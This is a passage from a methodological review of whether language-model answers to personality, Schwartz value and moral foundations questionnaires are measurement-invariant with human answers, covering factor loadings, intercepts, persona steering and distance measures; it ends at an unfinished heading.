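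Study 3 nevertheless missed the researchers' own standard. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .011, just over their limit of .010, but they describe this as approximate scalar invariance and count it as a success. The miss matters more than its size suggests, because the limit was probably too lenient in this case. The simulated answers were more strongly correlated than people's, which reduces the fall in CFI. If both groups had correlations as weak as people's, the same increase in chi-square would have lowered the CFI by about .015.

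The same adjustment for Study 4 gives a fall of about .009, which is still within the limit. Study 4 is therefore the only one of the four to pass the scalar test by the stated rule. However, its scalar model had an RMSEA of .086, slightly above the researchers' upper limit of .080 for acceptable fit.

The way the researchers chose the items also made passing the invariance test more likely. They kept items that formed clear factors in GPT-4o-mini's answers, then used the same simulated data in the test. A fresh simulated sample would have been easy to generate and would have given a fairer estimate of how well the factors fit. However, this selection explains the configural result better than the scalar one, because the researchers did not choose items for having the same intercepts in people and the model.

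Short subscales made unequal intercepts harder to detect. Study 4 had 13 items on five subscales, so at least two subscales had no more than two items. On a two-item subscale, the factor mean can account for some or all of a difference in intercepts. Study 3's subscales could not provide a much better check, since the whole questionnaire had nine items.

Averaging over three prompts has a limited effect on the central result because it cannot by itself make loadings or intercepts equal. It does strengthen the correlations between simulated answers, which makes the CFI less sensitive to misfit. The result also applies only to the average of the three prompts. If one wording raised an item's intercept and another lowered it, the average could pass even if each prompt failed separately.

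Residual invariance failed badly in all four studies, consistent with the unequal subscale variances. Factor means can still be compared without it, but a simulated respondent can't be treated as interchangeable with an individual person. Cipriani and colleagues draw the same distinction, recommending simulated data for early questionnaire design but not for studying individuals.

Scalar invariance did not mean similar scores. People and simulated respondents differed significantly on two of the three subscales in Study 3 and four of the five in Study 4. If the scalar model for Study 4 is right, those differences may reflect different levels of anxiety rather than differences in how the two groups used the items. Some of the gap could still come from the choice of personas, whose average age was 52.6, compared with 46.2 for the people.

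Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a language model interprets items through a "common semantic denominator", so factors found in its answers may carry over to people better than factors found in people's answers carry over to the model. The four studies cannot establish this, because the new questionnaires also differed from the old ones in length, subject and answer scale. Studies 1 and 2 are the better guide for value inventories because the Schwartz and moral foundations questionnaires, like the ones in those studies, were developed for people, and their items were not selected using a language model's answers.

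### What produces the shared factors

GPT-4o-mini answered each questionnaire in a single reply, so consistency within a reply may account for part of the factor structure of its answers. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they treated repeated draws from one model as if each came from a different person.

The source of simulated answers matters. For example, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė generated artificial employees from a Gaussian copula, a statistical model with no language ability that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different items correlate. They fitted it to 163 real employees and compared the output with the full sample of 263, using an index on which 1 means perfect similarity.

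The copula scored .82, compared with .81 for the best of 37 language models and .89 for the real answers of 100 employees. A classifier could barely distinguish the copula's data from human data, but it separated every language model's answers from people's almost perfectly. The copula had an advantage in the classifier test because it was fitted to all 263 employees.

Data generated by a copula fitted to people's answers should pass an invariance test against those answers, apart from sampling error, because the copula reproduces the means and correlations that the test examines. A copula has no attitude toward work, so passing the test shows only that two sets of answers fit the same measurement model.

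### Loadings in networks of items

Zhang and Ma ran the other substantial invariance test between people and language models. They used networks of items to compare people with their simulated "digital twins". On the first of two Big Five questionnaires, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings in people and twins. The twins' loadings were often stronger, and the differences recurred most often in neuroticism and openness.

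The second questionnaire gave better results. Every comparison reached partial metric invariance (some but not all items had equal loadings), and fewer than half of the items differed significantly. But the researchers had to remove items to obtain a common structure. In one comparison, with gpt-oss-120b, this removed all the agreeableness items, so agreeableness could not be compared.

Network loadings are standardised, so less random variation in the twins' answers could also have raised them. Zhang and Ma's results are therefore good evidence that the networks differ, but weaker evidence that the unstandardised loadings differ. They tested structure and loadings but not intercepts, so their results do not establish whether average trait levels can be compared.

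Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers using data from some of the real people. Adjusting each item for its typical error removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed how well the twins predicted individual answers to items.

A related method checks one item at a time for differential item functioning, which occurs when members of two groups with the same overall level have different chances of giving a particular answer. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this method to human learners and six chatbots on a school chemistry test and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. These tests have correct answers, unlike a value inventory, but the same method could identify value items that work differently in a steered model than in people.

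### Factor models fitted to each group separately

The study closest to assigning value profiles, *Not Yet* by Wang, Zou and colleagues, did not require any parameters to be equal. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 about 300 prompts, each with five adjectives describing one trait at one of nine strengths, such as "extremely friendly, extremely energetic". The traits came from the Big Five or the HEXACO-100, a longer questionnaire with six traits. The study compared the models' answers with those of 1,559 people on the BFI-2 and 7,204 people on the HEXACO-100.

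For GPT-4, the BFI-2 loadings had almost the same pattern as people's, with congruence coefficients from .97 to 1.00 on the questionnaire's 15 narrower factors. The factor models fit GPT-4's answers much worse by RMSEA, which ranged from .20 to .24, compared with .10 to .11 in people. When items correlate strongly, however, small model errors can produce a high RMSEA, and the SRMR differed less, at .05 to .09 compared with .05 to .06. GPT-4's structure was therefore probably closer to the human one than the RMSEA suggests. Still, high congruence does not establish that the loadings were equal, and the study did not test intercepts.

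The averages provide indirect evidence against scalar invariance. When Llama 3 answered with short personal descriptions instead of adjectives, its item means differed from people's by an average of .51 points. On the four-item facets, the typical difference fell to .33. The difference can shrink this way only if, after the usual rescoring, Llama 3's means were higher than people's on some items in a facet and lower on others.

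Under scalar invariance, all the gaps within a facet would point the same way, apart from sampling error. Half the items in each facet were reversed, so a preference for one end of the answer scale could explain the opposing gaps.

The adjective prompts also changed traits they did not mention. The average absolute correlation between Big Five traits was .57 for GPT-4 and .62 for Llama 3, compared with .28 in people. If value prompts have the same effect, telling a model to value fairness could also raise its scores for care or loyalty. A test of the fairness items alone would miss this, so a steered sample needs a factor model that covers all the values in the questionnaire.

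Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) gave a HEXACO personality inventory to 310 GPT-4 agents with individual biographies. They found a coherent and reliable personality structure in the agents' answers and compared it with results that Ashton, Lee and Goldberg published in 2004. This is a useful check on whether the answers are organised at all, but comparing the results of two separate analyses cannot test whether people and agents have equal loadings or intercepts.

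### Studies of averages, reliability and correlations

Many comparisons do not include a factor model. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) matched GPT-4o personas to 177 people and compared their answers on 91 psychological constructs. Some personas contained only demographic information, and others also contained the person's Big Five scores. This design can show how well a model predicts people's answers, but it does not test invariance.

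Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, had GPT-4o invent 826 Spanish students and answer a 24-item yes-or-no version of the Eysenck personality questionnaire as each of them. The questionnaire has four six-item scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (which covers impulsiveness and trouble following rules) and a "lie" scale for socially desirable answers. The researchers compared the means and reliability with published figures for real students and left the factor structure for later work.

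In Spanish, the simulated students averaged 2.21 on extraversion, compared with 4.56 for the real ones. Each simulated student answered the items very consistently (alpha = .97), and the standard deviation of their scores was 2.67. The largest standard deviation possible with that average on a 0-to-6 scale is about 2.89, so most of the simulated students must have scored near one end of the scale or the other.

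The personas' fields of study help explain the split. Simulated business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while arts and design students averaged 0.69. A factor fitted to these answers might largely describe the traits GPT-4o associates with different kinds of student.

The lie scale had the opposite problem. In Spanish, the simulated students gave such uniformly virtuous answers that the standard deviation was only .60, compared with 1.61 in people, and alpha was .13. A multi-group model would have had little variation from which to estimate the loadings. It would also have needed the real students' individual answers, or at least the covariances between items, because published means and standard deviations are not enough to fit it.

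In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 students simulated by GPT-4 Turbo. One simulated sample had no individual personas, and the other had personas with details such as age, field of study and housing. The questionnaire had only two items for each Big Five trait. Both simulated samples scored higher than the human students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower on conscientiousness.

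Adding personas increased the variation in the answers but did not make the relations between traits more human. The similarity between the simulated and human patterns of trait correlations was .37 without personas and .08 with them. Each figure summarises just ten pairs of traits, so the difference could easily be chance. The low similarity with personas is still a reason not to treat greater variation as a sign of a more human structure.

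## What is known for Schwartz value questionnaires

Researchers have tested the Schwartz questionnaires for invariance across dozens of countries. Loadings are usually roughly equal across countries, but intercepts are not. This affects several studies that compare language models with human data pooled over many countries, because the pooled average mixes scores that are not comparable.

### Tests between groups of people

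Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the 21-item questionnaire in the first round of the European Social Survey, which had 39,596 respondents in 20 countries. Their factor model fitted acceptably, with a CFI of .91. The CFI stayed at .91 when they required equal loadings across countries, but fell to .82 when they also required equal intercepts. They rejected scalar invariance because of this drop, although the RMSEA rose only from .01 to .02 and still suggested a good fit.

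The later 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of 19 values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 32 language versions, fitting a separate factor model to each of four broad groups of values. The table gives the CFI at each level, with the change from the previous level in brackets.

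| Group of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (such as benevolence and universalism) | .953 | .947 (−.006) | .877 (−.070) |
| Openness to change (such as self-direction and stimulation) | .941 | .930 (−.011) | .823 (−.107) |
| Conservation (such as security and tradition) | .940 | .933 (−.007) | .865 (−.068) |
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power) | .941 | .923 (−.018) | .803 (−.120) |

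Loadings were equal across groups for self-transcendence and conservation under Chen's limit, which allows CFI to fall by up to .010. Openness to change exceeded the limit by .001. Self-enhancement exceeded it by more, and its RMSEA was too high even at the configural level. Equal intercepts failed for all four values, with CFI falling by about seven to twelve times the limit. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this with so many groups, and they warn that presenting the averages as norms would be misleading.

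Translation can cause part of the problem. Rudnev (2013), in *Инвариантность измерения базовых ценностей по методике Шварца среди русскоязычного населения четырех стран*, compared people in four countries who had all answered the European Social Survey in Russian. Scalar invariance was still only partial, which Rudnev attributes to differences between the four Russian translations. If two translations into the same language can have different intercepts, the edited items that researchers often give to language models might too.

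Results are somewhat better under a looser test that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries. Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues, in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied this test to answers from 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation passed only in some of the countries. Self-transcendence includes universalism and benevolence, which are obvious targets for steering a model towards concern for others.

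Pooling people from different countries into one human reference sample can therefore be misleading. Suppose people in two countries value tradition equally, but the intercept of a tradition item (the average answer when the factor is at zero) is 3.6 in one country and 4.4 in the other. With equal numbers from each, the pooled average at that factor level is 4.0. A steered model that also averages 4.0 matches the pooled sample but neither country. A sample from one country, answering in the language used for the model, avoids this problem.

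### Neighbouring values overlap

Schwartz's theory treats values as a continuum, like colours on a colour wheel, so any division into ten or 19 values is partly a matter of convenience. Factor analysis has trouble separating neighbouring values on this continuum. For example, people who value power also tend to value achievement, and when a questionnaire has only two items for each, the estimated correlation between the two factors can reach or exceed 1.

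Davidov and colleagues found at least two pairs of values that they could not separate in each of the 20 countries, although every item loaded at .4 or more on its intended value. After merging such pairs, they could distinguish five to eight values, depending on the country. Of the 61 mergers, 59 joined neighbours on the circle. For the joint analysis, they combined power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven factors. Cieciuch and colleagues note that other tests of the 21-item version also separated only seven.

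Merging universalism and benevolence into one factor limits what a steering study can measure. If a researcher tells a language model to value all of humanity but not to favour its close friends, its universalism score should rise and its benevolence score should not. A combined factor cannot show this difference. Because the prompts varied the two values independently, the steered model's answers might separate them clearly, and the seven-factor model would then fit people but not the language model.

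The seven-factor model also needed cross-loadings, meaning that some items depended on a second factor. One stimulation item, for example, had a negative loading on the combined universalism and benevolence factor. The equation for such an item is

x = τ + λ₁η₁ + λ₂η₂ + ε

where η₁ is stimulation, η₂ is the combined factor and λ₂ is the cross-loading. If λ₂ is −0.2 in people and −0.5 in a steered model, raising the combined factor by one unit lowers the model's answer by 0.5 points instead of 0.2. The average would suggest that the model had lost interest in excitement, even if its level of stimulation had not changed. A metric test should therefore cover the cross-loadings as well as the main ones.

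The 57-item version separates neighbouring values better, but not perfectly. The self-enhancement model met all three of Schwartz and Cieciuch's fit criteria in only 22 of the 49 groups. It usually fell short because two of a value's three items, such as having ambitions and being successful, were closer in meaning to each other than to the third. Language models may respond even more strongly than people do to such similarities in wording.

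Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed the four groups of values separately to avoid cross-loadings between opposing values. This is reasonable for testing whether neighbouring values are distinct, but it omits the relation between opposing ones. Steering a language model towards universalism may well weaken power, but if the two values are in separate factor models, we cannot test whether they are related in the same way in people and in steered language models. A single factor model of all 19 values would have to estimate 171 correlations between factors, so it would need a large and varied steered sample.

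Testing one value at a time is simpler but does not test the structure. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* points out that a factor with three items fits perfectly by definition. The factor model estimates six parameters (three loadings and three residual variances) from six observed quantities (three variances and three covariances). Researchers can still test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal, but not whether the three items belong together.

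### The circle in language models

None of the language model studies in this section tested whether the models' loadings or intercepts matched people's. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, made the most detailed comparison of structure. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model answered all the items in one conversation, 300 times for each of five types of prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Half the runs used the male version of the items and half the female.

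The human benchmark was Schwartz and Cieciuch's sample of 53,472 people. For both people and models, Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlations between the 19 value scores and used multidimensional scaling to turn them into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together and opposing values far apart. They then rotated and shifted each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between corresponding values. A sum of 0 would mean that the maps were identical.

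The table averages their results over models and temperatures.

| Prompt | What it added to the instructions | Average distance from the human map | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | .70 | .42 to .92 |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby | .40 | .15 to .75 |
| Name | A title and surname | .39 | .12 to .71 |
| Generated persona | Two or three sentences written by the model | .36 | .22 to .58 |
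| Value anchor | A phrase expressing one value | .15 | .10 to .23 |

A value anchor was an instruction to answer as a person who was, for instance, "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different Schwartz questionnaire, so the prompts did not contain the items the model answered. Value anchors gave the closest map, or tied for it, in every case except the larger Gemma model at a temperature of 0.7, where demographic prompts did slightly better. With the basic prompt, the models' answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent across items about the same value.

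Rozen and colleagues also subtracted each run's overall average from its scores and ranked the values by their average scores. The rank correlation with people was above .8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but not for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

A model can reproduce much of the human order of values by putting benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. Across the 49 human groups, the median of the average scores ranges from 0.79 for caring about close others to −1.40 for power over people. Many values in between have similar scores, so a response habit that raised hedonism by only 0.2 points would move it from ninth place to sixth. Schwartz and Cieciuch consider metric invariance sufficient for comparing the order of values, but this change in hedonism's intercept would alter the order without violating metric invariance.

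### Why a matching circle tests neither loadings nor intercepts

Rozen and colleagues attributed the success of value anchors to the pattern of scores they produced. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and values on the opposite side scored lowest. Plotted around the circle, the average scores looked like a sine wave for every model except the smaller Gemma.

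A wave like this is enough to produce the circle. Let θ_i be the position of value *i* on the circle, as an angle, and let *a* be the position of the anchor. The expected score is then

s_i = c_i + A cos(θ_i − a)

where c_i is the value's average score over all anchors and A is the strength of the model's response. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the covariance between values *i* and *j* is

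Cov(s_i, s_j) = (A² / 2) cos(θ_i − θ_j)

Each value's variance is A²/2, so without random variation the correlation between values i and j is cos(θ_i − θ_j). This correlation is high for neighbouring values and negative for opposite ones, so the map is a circle.

Neither c_i nor A affects these correlations. A model that scored benevolence one point too high under every anchor would produce the same circle, although its average benevolence would be wrong. A model that responded twice as strongly to every anchor would also produce the same circle. If the answers also varied randomly, a stronger response would raise the correlations but might not change the order of the values around the circle.

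The circle also does not show differences between items, because each value score averages three answers. Suppose three universalism items load at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a steered model. The average loading is 0.6 in both groups, so the value score responds equally to the factor. The maps could match closely even though a metric test with enough data would reject equal loadings.

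The human data confirm that values can form the predicted circle even when intercepts are unequal. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's pooled data, the 19 values followed the theory's predicted order around the circle. All 49 groups of respondents matched the pooled map on its first dimension, with a congruence above .90, and 40 also did so on the second. However, the same people's answers failed the scalar test, which requires equal intercepts, for all four groups of values.

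Scaling can separate values that factor analysis cannot. Davidov and colleagues report that maps of the 21 items had a distinct region for each of the ten values in 15 of the 20 countries, although factor analysis distinguished at most eight values in any country. They suggest that scaling emphasizes how items differ, while factor analysis emphasizes what they have in common.

Rozen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the models have learned which values go together. They could have learned this from language alone, since embeddings of the questionnaire items recover similar dimensions without any respondents. The results do not establish that a model anchored to universalism has a level of universalism that can be compared with a person's.

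Rozen and colleagues released their simulated answers, and the human data are also available, so other researchers could try the missing tests. The value-anchor sample has only 38 different prompts (19 anchors in each of two versions of the questionnaire), too few for a factor model of all 57 items. Models of nine to 18 items, like Schwartz and Cieciuch's, might be possible, but a new sample with many combinations of several values would be better.

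### Comparing models with human averages and individual answers

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the 57-item questionnaire ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, 2024). They asked each model how well each item described the personality its creators had intended. For each of the 19 values, they tested whether a model's average differed from the median of the 49 human groups' averages. All four models scored higher than this median on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face (concern for one's public image).

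This comparison requires scalar invariance, which the researchers did not test between people and models. It also treats the human median as an exact number, although averages differ greatly between countries. For tradition, the median is −0.72 and the middle half of the groups lie between −0.94 and −0.33. A model that consistently scored −0.40 could differ significantly from the median and still be closer to it than many countries are.

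Hadar-Shoval and colleagues examined the factor structure of the language models' answers by fitting a separate factor model for each of ten values. Only four of the factor models met both of the researchers' thresholds for fit indices, and two others missed at least one. The benevolence model did not converge, and the fit of the achievement, hedonism and stimulation models could not be tested because each had only three items. The researchers conclude that the results support nine of the ten, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests.

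The sample was 40 questionnaires from four models, so it provided little more information about differences between respondents than four respondents would. Benevolence and conformity correlated at −.55, which conflicts with the theory because it places them near each other on the circle.

A much newer study avoids averages over people but still depends on intercepts. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to round 11 of the European Social Survey. They put 47 questions about values and opinions to the models, including the 21 Schwartz items, and used each model's most common answer over 20 runs. The models received no persona. For each person and question, the researchers calculated

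alignment = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

where a_p is the person's answer, a_m is the model's answer and R is the number of answer options. They then averaged over the questions. The models' overall scores on the questions that all of them answered ranged from .581 to .745. Richer and better-educated people tended to be closer to the models, and the average score was about .09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria.

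Answers near the middle of the scale tend to raise a score like this. If people's answers to a six-option item were spread evenly, a model that always answered 3 would score .75, and one that always answered 6 would score .58. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to choose midpoints, had the two highest overall scores. Wightman and colleagues concluded that differences in how extreme people's answers are could not explain the main group differences but might contribute to some, especially for these two models.

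The study did not test invariance between people and models. For the Schwartz items, it cites Davidov and colleagues' finding of metric invariance between countries, but its score compares individual answers, so differences in item intercepts between countries can change the score. Part of a gap between two countries could therefore reflect how people there use the items. The models answered only in English, while respondents answered in many languages. For most models, country explained noticeably less of the variation in alignment on the Schwartz items alone than on the full set of questions.

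### Shifting the answers with personas

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, studied how far demographic personas move a model's answers. They gave the PVQ-RR and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 200 random personas per questionnaire. On average, about 60 per cent of a model's answers fell on a single option. The researchers measured this concentration for each moral concern as

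I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers, which is highest when all six options are equally common. The index is 0 in that case and 1 if the answer is always the same. It averaged .50 for fairness and .46 for avoiding harm, but only .19 for authority and .17 for purity.

On the PVQ-RR, personas changed scores for some values much more than others. In an analysis of three models, average tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, and sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on tradition may partly reflect stereotypes. Such personas would also produce little variation in universalism from which to estimate its loadings.

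They interpret the results as a stable default orientation that personas cannot override. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, average answers correlated at about .99 between three separate sets of 200 personas, but all three sets came from the same pool of attributes, so their averages would be similar even if each persona changed the answers a great deal. The concentration of answers is better evidence, although it could also occur because answers crowd near the top of the scale. The study compared answers with and without personas, but it had no human sample and did not test invariance.

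In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models eight personas, such as someone aged 80 or over or someone on the political right, and measured how each persona shifted the ten value scores. They used cosine similarity to compare these shifts with the corresponding group differences in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 if the shifts and the group differences have the same direction and relative sizes across the ten values, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

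The average similarity was .60 on the 40-item version of the questionnaire and .47 on the 21-item version. Young and old personas matched people best on the longer version, at .95 and .89. The match was close to zero for women (.06) and people with a university education (.10).

Comparing shifts requires weaker assumptions than comparing averages, because any bias that is the same with and without the persona cancels out. The persona must still leave the intercepts unchanged, and the relative sizes of the loadings must be similar in people and models. Song and colleagues tested neither condition. Cosine similarity also does not measure the overall size of the shifts, which were more than three times as large as the human differences after standardisation. The personas may have exaggerated the differences in values, or models' answers may change more than people's for the same difference in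 values. An invariance test would help to distinguish these explanations if the loadings differ between people and models by more on some items than on others.

The study also examined whether the personas affected ordinary replies. The researchers used 520 prepared responses to real questions from users and advice seekers. People had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking, and the researchers used these ratings to link responses to values. They then calculated how likely each model was to generate each response. The personas changed these probabilities, but the changes did not resemble human group differences overall (average similarity −.03).

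Without personas, the two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of .74, but their correlations with the ranking from generated responses were only .28 and .31. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, predicted which responses they identified with. The probability of a prepared response depends on its length and phrasing as well as the values it expresses, but correcting for length did not remove the gap. This is evidence that a persona can make a model's questionnaire scores more human without doing the same for what the model tends to write.

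Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. To test this, they rewrote the 40 Schwartz items to make the values less obvious. On average, the intended value explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's scores on the original items and 43 per cent on the rewritten ones. However, the share fell in only five of eight models, and the result was not statistically significant. Training models to follow instructions raised the share from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. Giving both versions to people and to a steered model would show whether similar loadings between the two depend on wording that makes the value obvious.

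## What is known for moral foundations questionnaires

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is less well validated in people than the Schwartz questionnaires. Psychologists still disagree about whether its five foundations form five factors, and item intercepts often differ between countries. No study appears to have tested whether the MFQ's items have equal loadings and intercepts in people and in a steered language model.

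### Tests between groups of people

The least favourable results come from a 20-item short form, which students in 27 countries answered. The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine. In every country of the first set, the five-factor model gave an impossible solution, with at least one correlation between factors above 1. They then pooled these data and rotated the factors towards the expected pattern, but only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on their own foundation.

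A revised model, in which some items loaded on several factors, ran properly in six of the next nine countries. Its CFI was .870 at the configural level, .819 with equal loadings and .621 with equal intercepts, so it failed at every level. It ran properly in only two of the last nine countries. The short form, the fixed order of the items and the small national samples may all have contributed to the poor results, but two other questionnaires worked better in the same survey.

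*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports a more favourable result, finding support for five factors when it tested the short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies. But the loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the rest, so metric invariance failed here too.

The questionnaire has worked more consistently across groups within one country than across countries. Among Black and White students in the United States, the loadings for each foundation were equal but the intercepts were not. Among 2,282 adults in Sweden who answered the full 30-item version, the loadings and intercepts were close to equal across most social groups. The main exceptions were people with very low incomes or little education, whose answers fitted the factor models poorly.

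Across political groups in Sweden, the changes in fit for a five-factor model stayed within the usual limits. A six-factor model, which separates religious sanctity from disgust, failed the scalar test between left and right (the CFI fell by .015) and between supporters of different parties (.013). People furthest to the left contributed most to the configural misfit.

With added factors for the two question formats, relevance ratings and agreement ratings, all the fit indices were acceptable for respondents on the political left, centre and right. A comparison between people and a steered language model should probably include these factors too, because the language model may use the two answer scales differently.

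### The revised questionnaire

The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, giving six foundations with six items each. It drops the relevance ratings, and respondents instead rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Its developers tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. The six-factor structure fitted reasonably well when they applied it to all the countries at once, with a CFI of .896 and an RMSEA of .052.

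The study examined loadings and intercepts using alignment, a method that allows some parameters to differ between countries and searches for the solution with the fewest large differences. Each foundation had 114 loadings and 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries). The table gives the share that differed.

| Foundation | Differing loadings | Differing intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
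| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

The developers accepted up to 25 per cent, so only purity failed. Loyalty would also have failed with one more differing intercept. These results are much better than the original questionnaire's, but they do not show exact scalar invariance, and national samples of about 205 people make small differences hard to detect.

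All the items share one answer format, which is also a problem for research on language models. As with the Schwartz portraits, a bias tied to the format could raise a model's scores on every item, and a test of scalar invariance might not detect it.

### Overlapping foundations in the Norwegian sample

The human reference sample that Andersen and Dichas used shows why five factors are hard to separate. Care and fairness scores correlated at .61 among the 1,282 Norwegians. Both scales contain a good deal of random error, which weakens their correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, .62 and .64:

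.61 / √(.62 × .64) = .97

The same correction gives .96 for loyalty and authority. Alpha often underestimates reliability, so the true correlations may be somewhat lower. Even so, a researcher may be unable to separate care from fairness in the Norwegian data. If a steered model's answers also failed to separate the two, that would not show that the model differs from people.

### Half the models failed the attention check

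Andersen and Dichas tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three Qwen models, two NorMistral models specialised in Norwegian, and a small version of Gemma 4. To pass the attention check, a model had to answer 3 or lower on one control item and 4 or higher on the other.

The two researchers used each model's answer probabilities to calculate its probability of passing the test. They required at least 92.2 per cent, the share of the Norwegian respondents who passed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B met this standard. The other three models never exceeded 37.2 per cent, so any threshold between 37.2 and 92.2 per cent would have given the same result.

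The researchers then reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant the strongest endorsement and 6 the weakest, and converted the answers back before scoring. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B still passed, but Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99 to 30 per cent. It seems to have responded more to the position of the digits than to the meaning of their labels.

### Distance from the human average

To compare whole moral profiles, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

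d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the model's five foundation scores, μ contains the human averages, and Σ is the human covariance matrix, which describes how much people's scores vary and how they vary together. A difference between x and μ counts for less if people often differ from one another in the same way.

Care and fairness, for example, correlate at .61. Counting only these two foundations, a profile one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of 1.24. A profile one standard deviation above average on care and one below on fairness has a d² of 5.13, because few people score high on one and low on the other.

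The table gives the distances for the three models that passed. The Nordic persona described a typical Norwegian respondent. The distances in the third column of figures use foundation scores averaged across the normal and reversed scales.

| Model | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Averaged scores | Averaged scores with Nordic persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
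| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed attention check | None | 1.81 |

The persona reduced d² by 44 per cent for Gemma 4, 62 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 77 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B figure uses only the normal scale, on which d² fell from 11.59 to 2.69.

Reversing the scale had about as large an effect. Without any persona, it reduced the distance from people by 48 per cent for Gemma 4 and 51 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The order of the labels has nothing to do with moral values, so at least part of a model's distance from people reflects how it uses the scale. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which order gave the truer profile, so they averaged the two.

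The published distances also determine how far apart the normal and reversed profiles were. The squared distance of an averaged profile equals the mean of the two profiles' squared distances, minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. For Gemma 4, the mean is 4.11 and the averaged profile's distance is 3.65, so the two profiles were about 1.8 apart. The result for Qwen3-14B is almost the same. Reversing the label order thus shifted each model's profile by nearly as much as the distance that remained after persona steering.

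### Why a shorter distance says little about the items

A d² of about 2 is small compared with the average among individual Norwegians, which is about 5 because the average always equals the number of foundations. Gemma 4 was therefore closer to the centre than a typical person even before it received the persona. But a claim about a group concerns the group's average, and a d² of 2.05 means that Gemma 4 was still 1.4 human standard deviations from the Norwegian mean on some weighted combination of the five foundations.

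More importantly, a model can reach this distance even if its answers don't depend on the content of the items. A respondent who answered 4 to all 30 items would have a d² of about 2.0, calculated from the published means, standard deviations and correlations. That is slightly closer to the Norwegian average than Gemma 4 was with its persona.

A respondent who gave the same answer to every item would fail the attention check. The steered models passed it, so they were not repeating one answer. But the check has only two items, and neither measures a foundation. It can exclude a model that ignores the questions, but a model could pass it and still have the wrong loadings or intercepts on the fairness items.

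The formula for d² uses only the five foundation scores from the model. If a model answered two fairness items a point too high and two others a point too low, its fairness score and its d² would not change. The formula uses the human covariances to weight each difference, but does not compare those covariances with any from the model.

Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that, because they present each item in a fresh conversation, their method cannot test whether a model reproduces the human pattern, in which care and fairness correlate with each other and the three binding foundations form a second group. They also tried presenting the items together, but none of the Qwen models produced usable answers, and Gemma 4 answered only 27 of the 32 items on the normal scale and 19 on the reversed one.

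### What the personas changed

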